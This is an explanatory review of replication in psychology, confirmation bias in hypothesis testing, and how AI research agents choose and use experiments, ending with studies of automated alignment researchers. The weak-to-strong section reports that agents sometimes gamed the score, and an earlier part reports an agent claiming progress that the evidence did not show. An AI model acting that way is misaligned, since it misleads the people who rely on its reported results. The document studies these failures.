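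Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016), in *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*, tested 2,141 people in 23 laboratories. Their study was a registered replication report, which a journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the result. They used the procedure from a 2014 experiment by Chandra Sripada and colleagues that had found an effect. As Drummond and Philipp (2017) describe in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, people did an easy or a hard version of a task with the letter "e", and then a digit task that measured how quickly and consistently they responded. The digit task was harder when a digit's value conflicted with its position, as in "112", where the odd one out is a 2 in third place.

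The effect was 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. If we treat the estimate as normally distributed, this result is about 35,000 times as probable under no effect as under an effect of 0.30, which is half the published average. It is only 1.4 times as probable under no effect as under an effect of 0.10. According to *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise* (Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2016), all but one of the laboratories had predicted a substantial effect, so they were not a group of sceptics.

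Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs objected to the task. In older versions, people first formed a habit by crossing out every "e" on a page, then had to override it to follow hard rules. The 2016 procedure left out the first stage, so in their view people had nothing to override. Hagger and Chatzisarantis replied that people still had to hold back a quick response, and that earlier studies had reported depletion without the first stage. Discover's *The end of ego depletion theory* grants that other versions of the task were more common, but doubts that Baumeister and Vohs would have questioned the task if the result had been positive.

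This exchange shows that one failed exact repeat is weaker evidence against a theory when the field has tested that theory with many methods. Hagger and colleagues followed one study closely, but people who trusted the theory because of hundreds of other studies could still say that the team had repeated the wrong one.

Vohs then helped to lead a test that was much harder to excuse. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, asked experts on depletion to suggest tasks, and had the participating laboratories rate them for effectiveness and practicality before collecting data. They settled on two procedures, neither copied from a single study:

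- In 20 laboratories, people crossed out every "e" for 7 minutes. For the next 8 minutes they either carried on or followed new rules that depended on nearby vowels. They then tried to trace figures without lifting the pen, and two of the three figures were impossible.
- In 16 laboratories, people wrote about a recent trip for 5 minutes, with or without a ban on words containing "A" or "N". They then estimated quantities such as the number of seeds in a watermelon.

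They also stated in advance what they would conclude from different results. The laboratories sent their data to a researcher who had not worked on depletion. That researcher gave the key measures false labels and passed the data to separate analysts. The lead authors received the data only after the analysts had run the first tests.

The effect was 0.06, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14, in the main analysis, which included 2,461 of the 3,531 people. Vohs and colleagues calculated that the data were 4.4 times as probable under no effect as under their alternative, a range of effects centred on 0.30. The ratio is modest because that range included some small effects.

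The manipulation check worked as a partial positive control. People rated the depleting tasks at 4.5 out of 7 for effort and difficulty, compared with 2.6 for the easy versions, so the depleting tasks very likely demanded some effort. The ratings also counted against a simple version of the theory, in which more effort leads to worse performance afterward. The writing task produced a much larger difference in reported effort than the letter task (3.09 standard deviations against 0.46), but its effect on later performance was smaller (0.01 against 0.12). Vohs and colleagues caution that the two outcome measures may not have been equally sensitive.

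Some results hinted at a small effect. People in the depletion condition gave up on the figures about 27 seconds sooner, out of roughly 1,000 seconds. The planned exclusions had removed 30% of participants, many more than expected. With everyone included, the overall effect was 0.08 and statistically significant, though Vohs and colleagues treat that analysis as exploratory.

A third project, *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (Dang, Barker and colleagues, 2021), repeated a recent preregistered experiment in 12 laboratories with 1,775 people. Participants did the Stroop task, in which they named the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, and then a task in which they had to look away from a flash. The original experiment had found a medium-sized effect. The repeat found a statistically significant effect of 0.10, or 0.16 after excluding people who may have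 responded at random.

Weighting the three projects by their precision, with the third's estimated from its sample size, gives an average effect of about 0.07, with an interval from about 0.02 to 0.12. So some depletion may exist, but an experiment with 30 people per group would detect an effect of 0.07 only about 6% of the time. The older literature can't have been reliably detecting an effect that small. Selective reporting is a much better explanation of the older literature's effect of 0.62.

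### How often published findings repeat

Ego depletion could be an unusually bad case. The largest recent check comes from SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the American defence research agency. It involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). For one part of it, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018 (*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, 2026).

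The replications found a statistically significant result in the original direction for 49.3% of the papers, after weighting for papers with several claims. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Success rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen measures of success. The highest rate came from pooling the original and new data, which counts the original result as part of the evidence for its own replication.

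These failures don't mean that half the claims were false. The typical replication was almost certain to detect an effect as large as the original, but many true effects are probably smaller. With the median sample of 545 people, a study would detect a correlation of 0.10 only about 65% of the time. Estimated effects also inevitably shrink somewhat when researchers repeat only positive results. In a separate sample of 200 papers, Tyner and colleagues estimated that about 90% of the reported outcomes were significant, so published results have usually already been selected for being positive.

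Some of the repeats used existing data that the original researchers had not analysed, and these succeeded about as often as those that collected new data (51.4% against 47.8%). A different sample may therefore already be available for a close repeat, which would save the work of collecting new data.

Such results support Buck's argument, in *We Should Do More Direct Replications in Science*, that without direct replication researchers are much less able to tell which findings are worth extending or which details of the setting matter. Buck is responding to some funders' view that it is better to pay for studies that extend a finding than for studies that repeat it.

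### The case for changing the method

Simons (2014), in *The Value of Direct Replication*, argues that only direct replication by several laboratories can verify that an effect is reliable. That seems right for an effect produced by a particular procedure. But most researchers care about the procedure because of some broader idea. Zwaan (2013), in *How valid are our replication attempts*, concedes that a direct replication reveals more about the original finding than about the theory that predicted it. Tyner and colleagues also warn that an original study and its repeat may share a confound or a faulty measure.

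In 2016, the social psychologists Christian Crandall and Jeffrey Sherman defended conceptual replication on this basis. An exact repeat increases confidence in one way of producing and measuring an effect, while a successful conceptual replication increases confidence in the theory. If people quit a puzzle early after a tedious task, for example, they may be short of self-control or may feel that they have done enough for the experimenter. An exact repeat would reproduce the early quitting under either explanation. Crandall and Sherman thought that science would correct the errors that conceptual replication lets through, but correction was slow in the ego-depletion literature, which grew for more than fifteen years before its first large multi-laboratory test.

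Other writers think the two sides have drawn the distinction badly. No replication is strictly exact. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it now could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. Using Obama keeps the words and pictures the same, but he is no longer president. The right choice depends on which feature of Obama the original claim was about.

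Brian Nosek and Timothy Errington proposed in 2020 that a study is a replication if a success would raise confidence in the earlier claim and a failure would lower it. If only a success would change that confidence, they call the study a test of generalisability. By this standard the 2021 ego-depletion project was a replication, although it copied no single study, because before it began its organisers had chosen the tasks and committed to what they would conclude from the results.

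Also in 2020, the philosopher Edouard Machery defined replication in terms of sampling. An experiment has participants, treatments, measurements and a setting, and researchers may treat each as fixed or as one example from a larger class. A replication draws new examples from a class the claim already covers, which tests whether the result is reliable. Changing a fixed component extends the experiment to a new question. Machery concludes that "conceptual replication" is a confused term that psychologists should drop.

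The main practical benefit of both accounts is that they make researchers say what the original claim covers. A psychologist who says that depletion follows any demanding use of self-control has applied the theory to a very wide class of tasks, and can't easily dismiss one of them after it fails. Nosek and Errington's rule is also useful because it requires people to agree that a failure would count before they see one. In *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology*, Earp and Trafimow (2015) similarly ask whether a failed replication counts against the original result, the theory behind it, or neither.

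The same standards should apply to the original studies. In 2025, Eddie Harmon-Jones and colleagues argued that valid replications require valid methods. One of those colleagues, Brandon Schmeichel, had led the 2021 project with Vohs. A critic replied in Replication Index's *Valid Replications Require Valid Methods—And Originals Don’t?* The question in that title is fair, because if a task is too weak for a null result to count against the effect, earlier positive results from the same task need another explanation.

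### Many designs in one study

To test how much the choice of method matters, Justin Landy and colleagues (2020) gave up to fifteen research teams the same five hypotheses, about moral judgement, negotiation and unconscious attitudes. The teams designed their own tests without seeing one another's. Landy's group then randomly assigned these materials to more than 15,000 people in two samples, so differences in results between the designs could not come from differences in who took part.

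For four of the five hypotheses, materials from different teams produced significant effects in opposite directions. Even for the hypothesis with the narrowest range, the estimates ran from −0.37 to 0.26 standard deviations. The teams' skill at designing studies explained almost none of the variation. The combined results from all the designs supported two of the hypotheses but not the other three.

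This is awkward for both sides of the debate. An exact repeat of one team's design might give a very stable answer that another design would reverse, while a single conceptual replication could succeed or fail because of its materials. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true effect across designs, $D$ the number of designs and $N$ the total number of people, split equally between treatment and control, the average effect has a variance of about

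$$\frac{\tau^2}{D}+\frac{4}{N}.$$

With $\tau$ at 0.25, testing 4,000 people with one design gives a standard error of 0.25 for the average effect across designs. Nearly all of that error comes from the choice of design, so recruiting more people would hardly help. Spreading the same 4,000 people over twenty designs cuts the standard error to 0.06.

Beth Baribault and colleagues proposed doing this systematically in 2018. In what they call a metastudy, researchers list features of an experiment that might matter, such as the timing, the colours or the wording, and vary them at random across many small experiments. They then use a statistical model to pool the results and estimate how much the effect depends on each feature. Baribault's team demonstrated the approach with a study of subliminal priming, in which people respond to cues too brief to notice.

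A metastudy removes much of the asymmetry between success and failure. Critics can't blame a null result on one arbitrary setting that the researchers varied, and reporting the whole set prevents researchers from publishing only the versions that worked. Metastudies suit short computer tasks much better than five-year drug trials. Any feature the researchers hold constant can still be a flaw in every version.

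### Which to run first

Whether an exact repeat or a new method is better depends on why the claim might be false. In this example, the claim has an even chance of being true. If it is false, the original result was either a fluke, caused by chance and selective reporting, or the result of a flaw in the method. An exact repeat supports the claim 90% of the time if the claim is true or the method is flawed, and 5% of the time if the original result was a fluke. The new method has the probabilities given earlier and doesn't share the flaw. The table shows how much each study should reduce uncertainty about whether the claim is true.

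| | Chance or selection 40%, flaw 10% | Chance or selection 10%, flaw 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | 0.38 bits | 0.04 bits |
| New method | 0.19 bits | 0.19 bits |

An exact repeat is twice as informative as a replication from a different starting point when the leading rival explanation is chance or selective reporting. It is close to useless when the leading rival is a flaw that the repeat would share with the original study. With these numbers, the two kinds of replication are about equally informative when the rivals are almost equally likely.

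The best choice changes as results come in. If chance was the leading rival and the exact repeat succeeds, the probability of the claim rises to 80%, that of chance falls to 4%, and the flaw, at 16%, becomes the main worry. A second exact repeat would then provide only 0.02 bits of information, compared with 0.11 for the new method. If the first repeat fails, the probability of the claim falls to 11%, and most researchers could reasonably stop there. Researchers should therefore usually start with an exact repeat of a surprising result from a small study, then change the starting point if the result holds up. They can skip the exact repeat when chance is already a poor explanation, as it was for OPERA's 15,000 neutrinos and the dozens of cohort studies of hormone therapy.

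This rule assumes that the repeat isn't filtered the way the original was. If journals publish exact repeats only when they succeed, a string of successful ones is no better evidence than a string of varied ones. The rule also assumes some doubt about whether the new method can work. Without that doubt, the new method would always be at least as informative as an exact repeat. Researchers can reduce the doubt by randomly assigning participants to the original procedure or the new one. If the original works and the new one fails in the same laboratory, the likely reason is the change in method rather than the laboratory's competence.

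For ego depletion, the large projects have dealt with selective reporting, so repeating the letter-crossing task in another 36 laboratories would add little. The best remaining defence of a large effect is that the tests were all flawed because their depleting tasks lasted only minutes. In 2016, Hagger and Chatzisarantis still believed that depletion was real and resembled mental fatigue, but thought the usual short experiments were a problematic way to show it. A preregistered test of that view would need to change the starting point, perhaps by measuring self-control after several hours of demanding work.

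## Do people and AI systems choose discriminating tests on their own?

A person choosing between an exact repeat and a new method has to ask which result would distinguish between the explanations. In experiments since 1960, psychologists have found that intelligent people often don't ask this question. Computer scientists have recently begun running similar experiments on language models.

### The 2-4-6 task

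In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960), Peter Wason told 29 psychology students in London that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a simple rule. To discover the rule, the students wrote down other sets of three numbers, each with a reason for choosing it, and Wason told them whether each set fit. They were to announce a rule only when highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

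Six of the 29 students got the rule right at their first announcement. Another 22 first announced a wrong rule, most often that the numbers go up by two, and one never announced anything. In the end, 21 students found the rule.

A student who thinks the numbers go up by two will naturally try a triple like 8, 10, 12. The table shows what that triple and two others could reveal if the student's guess and the true rule start out equally likely.

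| Triple | Answer if the rule is "up by two" | Answer if the rule is "increasing" | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | Yes | Yes | 0 bits |
| 6, 4, 2 | No | No | 0 bits |
| 1, 2, 10 | No | Yes | 1 bit |

The first triple has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a hundred more like it would add nothing. Looking for a "no" doesn't help in itself, because 6, 4, 2 breaks both rules and would get a "no" under either. Wason points out that only a triple that breaks the guessed rule and still gets a "yes" can show that the guess is wrong.

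Of the 22 students whose first rule was wrong, 15 had not tried any triple that conflicted with the reasons they had given. The 22 had also tried fewer triples before announcing a rule, 3.7 on average compared with 8 for the six students who were right. Wason had asked everyone to use as few as possible, which may have encouraged some of them to stop early. Hearing that a rule was wrong didn't always make students drop it. In 16 of 31 cases, their next triple still fit that rule.

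Three different numbers picked at random are in increasing order one time in six, and they hardly ever go up by exactly two. Four random triples would therefore have exposed the mistake about half the time, which no number of triples chosen to fit the guess could have done.

### When testing expected positives works

Klayman and Ha (1987) argue in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that much of what psychologists call confirmation bias is a general habit of testing cases where the guess predicts a "yes". They call this the positive test strategy, and it is often the quickest way to find out that a guess is wrong.

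Suppose a guess covers a proportion $p$ of all cases. Let $a$ be the proportion of all cases that it covers wrongly and $b$ the proportion that it wrongly leaves out. Then

$$P(\text{error exposed by a positive test})=\frac{a}{p},\qquad P(\text{error exposed by a negative test})=\frac{b}{1-p}.$$

Suppose a doctor's rule of thumb flags 5% of patients as having a disease, and 5% of patients really have it. If 2% of all patients are false alarms and another 2% are missed cases, examining a flagged patient exposes an error 40% of the time, while examining an unflagged patient does so only about 2% of the time. Positive tests, such as examining flagged patients, are the better policy when what is being looked for is rare and the guess covers about as many cases as there really are.

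The policy fails when $a$ is zero, meaning that the guess is too narrow and every case it covers also fits the true rule. Wason's task is such a case, so it shows that the policy can fail badly but not that it is poor in general. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* adds that people can find Wason's rule without trying to disprove anything, and presents evidence that some of them reason counterfactually about their guesses.

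The strategy can even help people find the rule. In 1980, Ryan Tweney and colleagues told people to look for two rules, one for "DAX" triples and one for "MED" triples. Triples that fit Wason's rule were DAX, and all others were MED. About 60% of people got the rule right at their first announcement. A positive test of someone's MED rule is a negative test of their DAX rule, so their habit of running positive tests now produced the triples they needed.

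### How people choose interventions

Experiments on causal learning are closer to scientific practice, because people choose what to set and then watch what else changes. In 2003, Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked people to work out which of several imaginary aliens could read which others' minds. People first watched the aliens' thoughts, then put a thought into one alien's head. Their choices were better than random, but didn't match those that would maximise expected information gain over every possible network. A model in which people compared their favourite network only with versions of it that had some links missing fitted the choices better.

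In 2015, Anna Coenen, Bob Rehder and Todd Gureckis gave people pairs of possible wiring diagrams for a computer chip and let them switch on one component. Suppose that in one diagram A switches on B and B switches on C, while in the other A switches on both B and C directly. If the links never fail, switching on A turns on B and C under either diagram, so the result can't show which is right. Switching on B can, because C then turns on only under the first diagram. Many people nevertheless tend to choose the component with the most downstream effects, which here is A.

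This shortcut is the positive test strategy. Coenen and her colleagues found that a mixture of it and expected information gain described people's choices better than either did alone. People relied on the shortcut less after a series of problems in which it was useless, and more under time pressure. They could evidently calculate expected information gain, at least roughly, but didn't do so by default.

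Neil Bramley and colleagues studied longer series of interventions, also in 2015. Most people chose tests that were much more informative than random ones, though less informative than the best available. They seemed to forget much of the earlier evidence and to stick too closely to their current causal diagram. In later work, Bramley's group suggested that people keep a single diagram in mind and change it one link at a time. This saves much effort, but someone with only one diagram has no explicit rival to compare it with.

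### The same task for language models

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted Wason's task for language models. Each of their 80 test games began with a triple that fit four rules, including the hidden one. The model then alternated between guessing the rule and testing a new triple, for up to 45 turns. In five of the eleven set-ups, the model answered directly (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and three sizes of Qwen3), and in the other six it reasoned at length first (the same three Qwen3 models, QwQ, a version of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro).

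Success rates ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 model answering directly to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With reasoning switched on, the largest Qwen3 model tested a triple that conflicted with its current guess only about one time in eight, compared with about two times in five for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Among Wason's students, the ratio of conflicting to fitting triples averaged 1.79 for those whose first answer was right and 0.24 for the rest, although Wason counted conflicting and fitting triples slightly differently.

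Models that tested more conflicting triples found the rule more often. This correlation alone is weak evidence that the bias causes the failures, because a more capable model might do better at both. Turning on reasoning raised the largest Qwen3 model's success from 33% to 41% even though a smaller share of its tests were conflicting triples, so reasoning must have helped in some other way.

Jhaveri and colleagues also tried two prompts from research on people. The first told the model to build a triple opposite in some respect to its last one, and the second gave it Tweney's pair of rules. In the six set-ups that reasoned first, average success rose from 42% to about 56%. In the other five, the first prompt raised it from 19% to 25%, but the second lowered it to 13%. The prompts may also help in ways other than reducing the bias, since the first raised QwQ's success from 50% to 59% while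 its share of conflicting triples hardly changed.

Positive tests fail when rules are broad, as most of the hidden rules were. Relying on such tests would probably have hurt the models' performance less if the rules had been narrow. Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models on examples of prompted behaviour, and the benefit carried over to a task of working out which objects switch on a machine.

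### Scoring an agent's choice of experiment

A more direct way to judge an agent's experiments is to compare their expected information gain with that of other experiments it could have run. *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this in ten simulated settings, including the spread of a disease, the growth of sea mammals called dugongs, and a hidden source whose signal the agent can measure at any point. The researchers wrote the equations behind each setting, so they could calculate the expected information gain of any experiment. An agent's "regret" is how far the expected information gain of its chosen experiment falls below that of the best of 100 random experiments.

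Of six models, GPT-4o had the lowest regret. Qwen2.5-32B predicted well in some settings but had higher regret, so a model that predicts well doesn't necessarily choose good experiments. Telling the agent what the numbers represented often made its predictions worse. In the signal task, for example, it might assume that the signal faded symmetrically around the origin and never revise that assumption. Letting the agent write and fit statistical models didn't reliably help, partly because the equations it chose tended to be too simple.

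These scores measure how well an agent narrows down the unknown quantities in the true equations, not whether it would choose an experiment that separates those equations from wrong ones. Two of the ten settings use a language model to play the human participants. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), which combines a language model with a Bayesian calculation to choose the next experiment, leaves those two out because they test the simulating model's preferences rather than the discovery of a mechanism.

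### What agents do with the results

A discriminating experiment is wasted if the agent doesn't use the result. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight areas. The tasks included identifying the ions in a solution and working out a hidden circuit. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, each with two kinds of scaffold (the software that passes the model's requests to its tools and returns the results).

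They then classified the steps in the agents' written reasoning. In 68% of the records, the agent obtained evidence but did not use it. It made a claim it never tested in 53%, and it revised a belief because of a contradictory result in only 26%. Agents applied several independent lines of evidence to one hypothesis in 7% of the records.

The 68% includes tasks in which the agent mostly had to follow a known procedure, where ignoring a result may do little harm. In tasks that required testing hypotheses, the figure was still 60%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under study, did the labelling. A model can also use evidence without writing that it did. It is unclear how often scientists' working notes would show the same gaps.

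*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a smaller scale. An agent with ordinary planning instructions went from hypotheses to tests to evidence, then to more hypotheses or tests, without stating a belief and updating it. The agent completed the full cycle, including stating and updating beliefs, when a protocol required it to record each hypothesis, its probability and the evidence for every change. This shows that the protocol produces the records, but not that it makes the beliefs more accurate.

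The agent sometimes reads far too much into a result. *Agon* (2026), which describes an automated research system and its failures, gives the example of a robot-control experiment in which the training error fell from 0.37 to 0.09. The system reported that the robot was learning, although the robot's success rate was still exactly zero. Training error is likely to fall whether or not the robot can do the task, so the drop is weak evidence either way.

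### EvoSCM and its baselines

EvoSCM, the system by Zhao and colleagues that picks interventions by disagreement, doesn't rely on the model to think of rivals unprompted. It normally keeps six causal hypotheses, each with a graph, equations and hidden factors. In each round, it works through these steps:

1. The agent works out what each hypothesis implies about the hidden factors, given all the evidence so far.
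2. It picks the intervention on which the hypotheses' predictions differ most.
3. It records each hypothesis's prediction, then runs the experiment.
4. It turns the errors into rules about what has to change and revises the hypotheses, with small changes first.
5. It discards any revised hypothesis that contradicts earlier results or is internally inconsistent.

The agent records its predictions first, so it can't decide afterwards that a hypothesis had predicted the result. In one simulated world, it began with a force inversely proportional to distance. By round 30, errors at middle distances had led it to add a factor that weakens the force faster, and by round 59, errors at short range had led it to soften the force there, which gave the correct law.

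Zhao and colleagues compared EvoSCM with the agent supplied with each benchmark and with four ways of improving that agent. GEPA rewrites the agent's instructions, ReasoningBank stores lessons from earlier attempts, ModelSMC searches for probabilistic models, and PiEvo revises principles written in ordinary language. In each comparison, all methods had the same language model and experimental budget. On invented laws of physics, EvoSCM raised GPT-5.5's success on a single attempt from 7% to 56%, while the best of the other methods reached 11%. It raised GPT-5.4's success from 2% to 38%. On gene networks, EvoSCM raised the share of completely correct graphs from 19% to 77% with GPT-5.6-Luna, compared with 34% for the best alternative. It also did best on all 14 materials-design tasks, using a Qwen3.6 model.

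The researchers then removed parts of the system to see which mattered. The table gives scores for how well the agent explained the physical laws, using GPT-5.5.

| Version | Explanation score |
|---|---|
| Agent supplied with the benchmark | 51.6% |
| EvoSCM with six hypotheses | 75.1% |
| EvoSCM with one hypothesis | 63.3% |
| EvoSCM with random experiments | 47.5% |
| EvoSCM with hypotheses in ordinary prose | 48.2% |
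| EvoSCM with free rewriting of hypotheses | 70.7% |

The version with only one hypothesis had no disagreement between hypotheses to guide its choice of experiments, but it still achieved about half of the improvement over the supplied agent. The other half seems to depend on having rival hypotheses. The version with random experiments shows that the choice of experiment matters a great deal, but random choice is a weak comparison because an agent left to itself doesn't choose at random. Letting the model pick its own experiments, with everything else unchanged, would show how much the selection rule adds to the model's own judgement.

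These results all come from simulations, where interventions take few resources and the right answer is known. Zhao and colleagues say the next step is to test EvoSCM with noisy measurements and resource-intensive interventions.

### Does the habit have to come from the model?

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that a trained scientist asks of any result, even a welcome one, what the evidence would look like if the hypothesis were wrong. People need training to do this, a point for which they cite Wason. In their view, current agents don't ask this reliably, and answering the question when prompted differs from asking it unprompted. They think larger models and better scaffolds won't be enough to fix this.

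Their main evidence on this point is the study by Ríos-García and colleagues. Kevin Jablonka and N. M. Anoop Krishnan co-wrote both papers, so the two should count as one finding.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a yeast-research robot that Ross King's group developed from their 2004 system. Adam represented its rival hypotheses in formal logic and used a rule to select experiments that discriminated among them, so it didn't need a general disposition to doubt itself. EvoSCM applies much the same idea to language models.

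Estimates of how much a scaffold helps differ widely, possibly because the studies tested different kinds of scaffold and different models. Ríos-García and colleagues attribute 41.4% of the explained variation in success to the model's reasoning ability and only 1.5% to the scaffold. That 1.5% reflects the difference between two general-purpose scaffolds, neither of which is built around a list of rival explanations or a rule for choosing between them. In the physics tests by Zhao and colleagues, adding EvoSCM to GPT-5.5 raised success by 49 percentage points, while replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 in the supplied agent raised it by 5. These models were also newer than those in the first study and may have been better able to use the extra structure.

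The 2-4-6 results partly fit both views. Most of the models rarely tested against their own guess by default, as Bisht and colleagues would expect, but a short prompt improved the ones that reasoned first. Bisht and colleagues recommend giving agents a lasting record of their beliefs and choosing experiments by expected information gain, which is close to what EvoSCM does. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether these measures will be enough without changes in training.

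The scaffolding view faces its most serious difficulty when the list of rival explanations omits the true one. In the study by Cang, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol had to find an equation with a narrow peak that the starting data missed. Random sampling would have measured inside the peak in 82% of trials. Sonnet did so in 59%, and GPT-6.1-Sol, which followed its equations' disagreement more closely, did so in 3%. Before GPT-6.1-Sol reached the peak, its leading equations typically differed by at most 0.68 times the measurement noise. When two equally likely curves are that close, one measurement provides less than a tenth of a bit of information about which is right. An agent that calculated this expected gain, instead of just measuring where its equations disagreed most, would have had a warning that more tests between them would yield little information.

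Asking more models for rival explanations may not add many distinct ones. Bisht and colleagues asked twelve models for new hypotheses based on published papers. For papers on materials, taking ten hypotheses from ten different models, instead of all ten from one model, raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6.

Sonnet recovered the full equation in all ten trials in which it measured three or more positions inside the peak. It had more trouble getting that much evidence, partly because about four-fifths of its measurements were at whole numbers. It missed all nine peaks that lay between whole numbers.

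A fairer test of the dispute would give one recent model the same budget under three conditions: choosing its own experiments, choosing them after writing down rival explanations and their predictions, and following a rule for choosing them. The initial list of explanations would include the true one in only half of the problems. If a scaffold can supply the missing habit of choosing discriminating tests, the rule should help in both halves. If Bisht and colleagues are right, the rule should lose most of its advantage when the true explanation is not on the list.

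## What happened when results from automated research systems were tested from outside?

Most tests of how agents choose experiments use simulated worlds, where the researchers already know the answer. When an automated research system reports something new, no one knows the answer in advance, so the claim has to be checked against other evidence. Several such claims were tested this way in 2026, with mixed results.

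### A weak teacher and a strong student

In April 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its agents had beaten human researchers on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. The problem is how to train a capable model when the only teacher is a less capable one. People may face a similar difficulty if they have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. In the main task, the models judged which of two chatbot replies was better. The student had to learn from the teacher's labels, some of which were wrong. The agents tried to raise a score called "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

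$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's accuracy}-\text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that is right 64.6% of the time has a PGR of 0.23, and one that is right 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work at a cost of about $18,000. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in 112 hours, so some of the agents' advantage may come from making more attempts. The paper also suggests that generating many ideas might make up for poorer judgement about which ones are promising.

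Two main rival explanations could account for the winning score without the agents having found a generally good method. The first was selection, since the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and the winning score was the best of many attempts on the same test questions. The second was that the method exploited some peculiarity of the chat data or of these two models. The agents also sometimes gamed the score. Such shortcuts could still work on harder questions of the same kind, so Wen and colleagues recommend testing agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

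They applied two of the agents' methods to checking mathematical answers and computer code, adjusting the methods' settings but not the methods themselves. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still about twice the score of the best human-tuned method. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on coding. It relied heavily on the student's own guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

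The mathematics result makes both rival explanations much less likely for the best method, since the agents had not optimised the method on those questions. The result doesn't show that the method would work with other models, because the test used the same teacher and student.

The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score on new test questions rose by 0.5 points, which was within noise. Anthropic calls the tested method the agents' "most effective method", but the technical report by Wen and colleagues identifies the tested method as one that had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task, not the one that reached 0.97. Neither account describes a production trial of the 0.97 method.

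The method in the production trial estimates which of the teacher's labels are wrong by combining them with the strong model's own preference between the two replies. Wen and colleagues report that Sonnet's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect that they asked for those preferences badly, because they had the model choose A or B in a single step without reasoning first. They also say that agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models they were developed on.

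Both explanations predict the null result, so it can't distinguish between them. Repeating the trial with a better way of asking Sonnet for its preferences could, because a gain should appear if the questioning was at fault but not if the method depended on the original models. It would also help to include a method already known to work in production as a positive control. If that method also failed to raise the score, the trial was probably not sensitive enough to detect an improvement.

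### Ten alignment failures

A second Anthropic study, published in August 2026, gave agents more varied tests to optimise. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, covered ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception, flattery and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to train it out of a small open model. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

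The agents were scored on three to five public benchmarks at once, and a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero. Chen and colleagues then tested the leading methods in three other ways.

| Test | Result | Rival it makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark the agents never saw | The top method beat the untrained model on all ten failures | The method only fits the benchmarks the agents optimised |
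| Conversations of up to five turns, in which another AI model invents new scenarios | Less of the unwanted behaviour in almost every comparison | The method only works on fixed questions |
| Models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger | The improvement remained | The method depends on one small model |

The unseen benchmark was a bigger change for deception, where it was a different benchmark, than for power seeking, where it consisted of new games from the collection the agents had already used. Chen and colleagues also used the unseen benchmark to choose which method to put through the other two tests. The conversations are therefore a less biased test of that method, because it wasn't chosen for doing well in them.

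Some evidence suggests that these tests can detect overfitting. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the resulting method did not generalise. Without that comparison, one could suspect that the unseen benchmarks were so similar to the originals that almost any method would have passed.

The tests do not rule out errors shared by the people and models that ran them. The same team selected the benchmarks, wrote the instructions for the conversations and ran the evaluations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted the conversations and judged them. Language models tend to share errors, and any blind spot Sonnet shares with the Claude agents that designed the training could affect both the conversations and the judgments. Shared errors are less of a worry because some of the benchmarks used fixed scoring rules and the agents were not allowed to train the small models on a stronger model's answers.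 Human judges, or a judge from another company, would test for shared errors more directly.

The safety gains may also have come with losses in other abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if its 95% confidence interval on a test of general ability lay entirely below the untrained model's. They acknowledge that this check catches only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them.

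Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between them is statistically significant. If the two intervals are about equally wide, a direct comparison would detect a drop of 8 or 9 points, so each of those five drops would probably be significant. If training had no effect on instruction following, all ten comparisons would show a drop only about once in 1,000 tries. The true probability is higher because the runs shared test prompts, and some shared an untrained model, but some loss of ability still seems likely.

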